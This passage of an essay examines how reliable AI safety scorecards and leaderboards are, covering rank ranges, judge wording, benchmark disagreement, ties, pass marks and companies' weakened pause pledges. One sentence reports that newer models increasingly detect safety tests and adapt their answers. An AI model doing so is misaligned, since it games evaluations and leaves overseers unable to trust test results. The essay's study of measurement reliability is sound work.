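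The audit used a tool from the JRC to recalculate the ranking in 47 ways. Seven methods of scaling, three sets of weights and two kinds of average make 42 versions, and the other five compare countries only by rank or by pairwise wins. Adeleke and colleagues call the audit independent, although one of them, Daniela Benavente, co-wrote the tool's user guide. The ranges they publish are much wider in the middle of the table than at the ends:

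| Country | Published rank | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1 | 1 |
| Latvia | 9 | 8 to 23 |
| China | 42 | 40 to 72 |
| Ukraine | 44 | 26 to 49 |
| South Africa | 77 | 48 to 79 |
| South Sudan | 135 | 135 |

China's rank is near the top of its range and South Africa's is near the bottom, but the ranges overlap, so the 35 places between the two countries are weak evidence that China governs AI more responsibly. About a third of the countries have ranges wider than ten places.

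The choice of weights affected ranks more than the method of scaling, which made little difference. Using the geometric mean changed ranks the most, especially with equal weights, because many countries score zero on some indicators. Leaving out a single indicator had almost no effect. Even leaving out the most influential one, the share of low-carbon energy, moved the 135 countries by only 34 places in total.

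Adeleke and colleagues write that this sensitivity "should not be perceived as a weakness of the index", but as a reason to collect better data on civil society so that they can give it more weight later. They also defend the ordinary average as suitable for a field in which most countries have only just started. The first point is reasonable, but their defense of the average is harder to accept because the published ranges leave out the geometric mean, the choice that moved ranks most. A reader who doesn't already agree that good policy can make up for a missing civil society therefore can't tell from a country's range how far its rank could move.

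The geometric mean in the audit penalized a zero only mildly, because it adds 50 to each of the three main scores before multiplying and subtracts 50 afterwards. A country with 60 for policy, 60 for background conditions and 0 for civil society gets 54 under the ordinary weighted average and about 51.7 under this rule.

The equivalent for the AI Safety Index would be a short table of each company's rank under a geometric mean and with each domain left out in turn. The Future of Life Institute has the domain scores and could produce the table in an afternoon. Small teams can do such checks too. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (Rost, 2026), a single-author index of 31 jurisdictions, works through the OECD's checklist.

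Safety leaderboards have more choices to vary than journal and university rankings do. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that moderate content, tests its ranking by leaving out each of its seven source benchmarks in turn and by using fewer items from each. With 50 items per source instead of 200, the five moderators kept exactly the same order in 92% of 200 random draws. Safety leaderboards should also vary the judge. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) tried 12 wordings of the instructions to an AI judge. The safest and least safe of six models kept their places, but some in the middle swapped, and the share of copyright answers labelled harmful varied by almost 40 percentage points.

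### Nine companies and seven reviewers

Stability intervals suit leaderboards, which have hundreds or thousands of questions to resample, but not company scorecards. The institute chose the AI Safety Index's 37 indicators deliberately, so resampling them at random would mean little.

It also covers only nine companies, and small groups can produce striking patterns by chance. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, compared two safety tests for AI agents on seven models and found a rank correlation of −0.64, which looked like a trade-off between two kinds of safety. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they drew groups of seven at random from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

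Disagreement between reviewers is a bigger source of uncertainty for a scorecard, and its makers can measure it. Suppose three reviewers give a company a B, a C and a D in one domain. The average is 2.0, but it would be 1.5 without the first reviewer and 2.5 without the third. A scorecard could publish that range, 1.5 to 2.5, without naming anyone. If only two people grade a domain, the range reveals both grades, though not who gave which. This is another reason to have at least three reviewers per domain.

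### Separate results for separate dangers

Reporting dimensions separately matters more for AI safety than for universities, because safety tests can rank the same models very differently. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) compared 12 models on four tests. Agreement between the tests was 0.10 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (identical rankings), which is no better than chance. In the 18-model comparison by Wang and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B ranked first for not completing harmful tasks and last for recognising harmless behaviour as harmless. An average would put it somewhere in the middle and hide both results.

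The AI Safety Index already publishes a grade for each domain, and AILuminate publishes one for each hazard. But two columns with the same label may measure different things. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, tested 13 models on five benchmarks that all take their harm categories from AI companies' usage policies. If "privacy" meant the same thing in every benchmark, two benchmarks should rank the models on privacy more similarly than one benchmark ranks them on privacy and on other harms. Only four of the ten categories passed this kind of check. The benchmarks agreed fairly well on fraud and adult content, but not on privacy, political campaigning or hate. A dashboard with a column for privacy should therefore name the test its scores come from.

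### Open data and secret questions

Company scorecards can publish nearly all of their data. The first edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index included its data, scoring protocol and reasons for each score, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. Adeleke and colleagues released their survey data and scoring script, so anyone can calculate the ranges they left out. The AI Safety Index includes its evidence and the companies' survey answers, but not the reviewers' individual grades.

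Developers can train a model on a leaderboard's questions once they are published. MLCommons keeps AILuminate's questions secret, but that also stops outsiders from checking whether they are any good. A leaderboard could publish its scoring rules immediately and each set of questions when it retires them.

The scoring rules may matter more than the questions. Khan and Hadfield-Menell ran the same answers through the scoring systems of all five benchmarks. For one set of questions, the strictest system rated 97% of the answers unsafe and the most lenient rated 12% unsafe. Across the study, they found that changing the scoring system affected a model's unsafe rate more than changing the questions did, but they call this only suggestive because they had so few models. Publishing the rules also has a drawback, since developers could tune their models to score well under them.

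### Evidence from the companies themselves

CWTS can rank universities without asking them for anything. Graders of AI companies can't fully do the same, because much of the evidence, such as how companies use new models before release and how well they protect model weights, exists only inside the companies. Outside testers don't entirely solve this. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* argues that testing achieves little if the testers can't verify that a model is safe to release and the company doesn't have to listen to them.

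A scorecard that excluded all company data would leave some of the most important practices ungraded. Graders can instead mark which facts come from a company and look for a second source. The Future of Life Institute highlights survey answers in its grading sheets, and its 2026 survey asked companies about their financial and other ties to outside evaluators. The institute also maps its indicators to AI laws in California, New York and Illinois. If companies' reports under such laws become public, graders could compare them with the survey answers, as Thaddeus compared Columbia's two counts of part-time faculty.

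### Ties

Ignoring small differences in scores has no downside. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, recommends reading its rankings as broad tiers, because rewording a task mostly changed the order of models with similar scores. The AI Safety Index could do the same and list Z.ai and Alibaba, which were 0.01 apart, as tied.

Tiers can't always show which models are tied, though. Suppose three models score 80, 77 and 74, and gaps of less than 4 points don't count. The first ties with the second and the second ties with the third, but the first beats the third. Any set of tiers will either separate two tied models or put the first and third together. Letter grades have the same problem, which is how OpenAI lost a grade over a change of 0.03. Showing a margin of error next to each score avoids this.

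### Keeping the measure stable

Publishers of AI safety scorecards have more reason than university rankers to change their indicators, because models and their dangers change within months. An index with a fixed set of indicators would have missed companies' move into military work, which the AI Safety Index now grades. A twice-yearly scorecard can also be out of date soon after it appears, so publishers should label each grade with the model it covers.

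When Adeleke and colleagues rebuilt their index between editions, they compared countries with 2024 only on simple facts, such as whether a country has a framework and whether it is binding, and not on overall scores. To do this, they matched 14 of the new indicators to old ones and reassessed earlier evidence where the definitions had changed. An AI scorecard could likewise keep a fixed core of indicators and report changes only for that core. A leaderboard could run a few old models on every new test, for as long as their developers keep them available, to measure how much harder the test has become.

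### Matching indicators to a purpose

A good test can still give a misleading score for a particular decision. R-Judge, one of the benchmarks that Wang and colleagues examined, asks models to read records of AI agents at work and label each one safe or unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. If π is the share of records that are unsafe, a program that answers "unsafe" every time gets

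F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a program that labels every record unsafe without reading it gets an F1 score of 0.69, a higher score than five of the 21 models with valid results. A company that wants a model to monitor its agents also needs to know how often the model raises false alarms, and a company choosing an agent needs a different test. Wang and colleagues point to BenchmarkCards, a standard format for stating a benchmark's aims, intended uses and limits. Safety leaderboards could adopt it without changing their questions.

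Unlike a journal, a model may also detect a safety test and adapt its answers. OpenAI says its newer models increasingly do this, according to AIAIAI.FYI's news page *AI safety*.

### Ranks or values

CWTS tells readers to look at the values behind the ranks, but an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems argues that the order of models usually carries over from one set of test data to another, while their scores do not. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) tested image-recognition models on a new set of pictures. In one version of the new test, each of the 13 best models lost between 0.5 and 1.0 percentage points, and none moved more than one place. *SHELF* (2026) reports a similar result for 24 models that assign subjects to texts. Their rankings on two real collections had a correlation of 0.958.

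If the new data are slightly harder for every model, scores would fall but the order would stay the same. This is consistent with CWTS's warning that large gaps in rank can reflect small gaps in performance on the same data.

Ranks on safety leaderboards may not be stable, however. According to the Max Planck essay, the stability doesn't extend to benchmarks that combine many tasks. Adding a weak model to one of these can change the order at the top, just as Cedar's new teachers reversed the order of Alder and Birch. Some language models may also have had more practice for a test than others. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) found that the rankings from two mathematics tests agreed much more once every model had prepared for each test in the same way.

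A rank also doesn't show whether the best model is safe enough. To judge that, readers need the model's score and the range of scores that are possible. *The Quest for Reliable Metrics of Responsible AI* (Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a measure of unfairness that supposedly runs from 0 to 1. If no system can score below 0.3 or above 0.6, a score of 0.5 is two thirds of the way from the best possible result to the worst, even though it looks middling.

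### Whether grades change companies

The best argument for a single grade is that it attracts attention, which may push companies to improve. When the AI Safety Index came out in July 2026, the summary of AFP's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) began with Anthropic's top score. But journalists also report findings that have no number. The headline and summary of Here & Now's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) mention no grade or rank.

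The evidence on whether companies improve after being graded is mixed. Every company in the first two editions of the transparency index disclosed new information for the second, and Wan and colleagues say that companies developed internal procedures for their reports. But some of the disclosures didn't last. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025.

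The five large companies in the index that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, all ranked around the middle in 2025. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid a bad rank but have little reason to seek a very good one. Their explanation is a guess, and fear of lawsuits over training data could also explain why the companies don't disclose more.

Grades seem to have even less effect on promises that are expensive to keep. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause development on their own if their models approach dangerous limits. The index had already graded all four. Several companies did publish fuller safety frameworks, but legal deadlines in the United States and Europe were approaching, so they may have done so because of the law rather than the grades.

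The companies might have retreated further without the grades, and nobody has a comparison that could settle this. Researchers could make one when an index adds an indicator, by checking whether companies improve more on that practice than on similar ones the index still doesn't grade. For now, the evidence suggests that grading gets companies to disclose more, at least for a while. It doesn't show that an overall grade does this better than separate grades for each domain would, and domain grades can also make headlines, such as "No company above a D+ for existential safety."

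### Minimum standards instead of ranks

One severe failure can outweigh many strengths, but an average can hide it. The AI Safety Index's reviewers criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a school in Iran that killed many children. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, pointed out that Anthropic still came first in the index. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know how the military had used the company's system, so Anthropic's part in the strike is uncertain. But even a proven failure of this kind would fall under only one or two of the index's 37 indicators.

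Adeleke and colleagues try to solve this problem by reducing a country's score if its government uses AI in unacceptable ways, such as social scoring. The penalty is 4% for one documented case and rises to a maximum of 10% for four or more. A country with 70 points and four cases therefore ends up with 63 and still ranks above a country with 60 points and no cases. Adeleke and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty may also miss abuses in countries where activists and journalists can't document them.

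A minimum standard is stricter than a weighted average. If companies needed at least a D in all six domains, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would pass on their Summer 2026 grades, and the other six companies would fail however well they did in other domains. If the minimum were a C-, no company would pass. The result depends heavily on which minimum grade is chosen, though not on how the domains are weighted.

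Whether a model passes a safety test also depends on which scoring system marks its answers. Khan and Hadfield-Menell ran the same answers through five scoring systems. With a limit of 20% unsafe answers, those answers would pass under one system and fail under the other four. The treatment of ambiguous answers could also decide whether a model passes. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) found that models' ranks on AIR-Bench and HarmBench shifted substantially depending on how ambiguous answers were treated.

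Chance also affects whether a model passes when its true rate of unsafe answers is close to the limit. Suppose a model passes if it gives unsafe answers to at most 5% of 500 requests. A model with a true rate of 6% has about a 20% chance of passing, and a developer with five such versions has about a 67% chance that at least one will pass. To let a model with a true rate of 5% pass no more than one time in twenty, testers would have to allow only 16 unsafe answers instead of 25.

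A pass mark also gives companies no reason to do better than the minimum, and they may try to lower the mark. Companies now mostly write their own limits, and the institute's reviewers called the weakened pause pledges a "moving goalpost". Someone other than the companies would have to set the pass mark and publish it before the tests begin.
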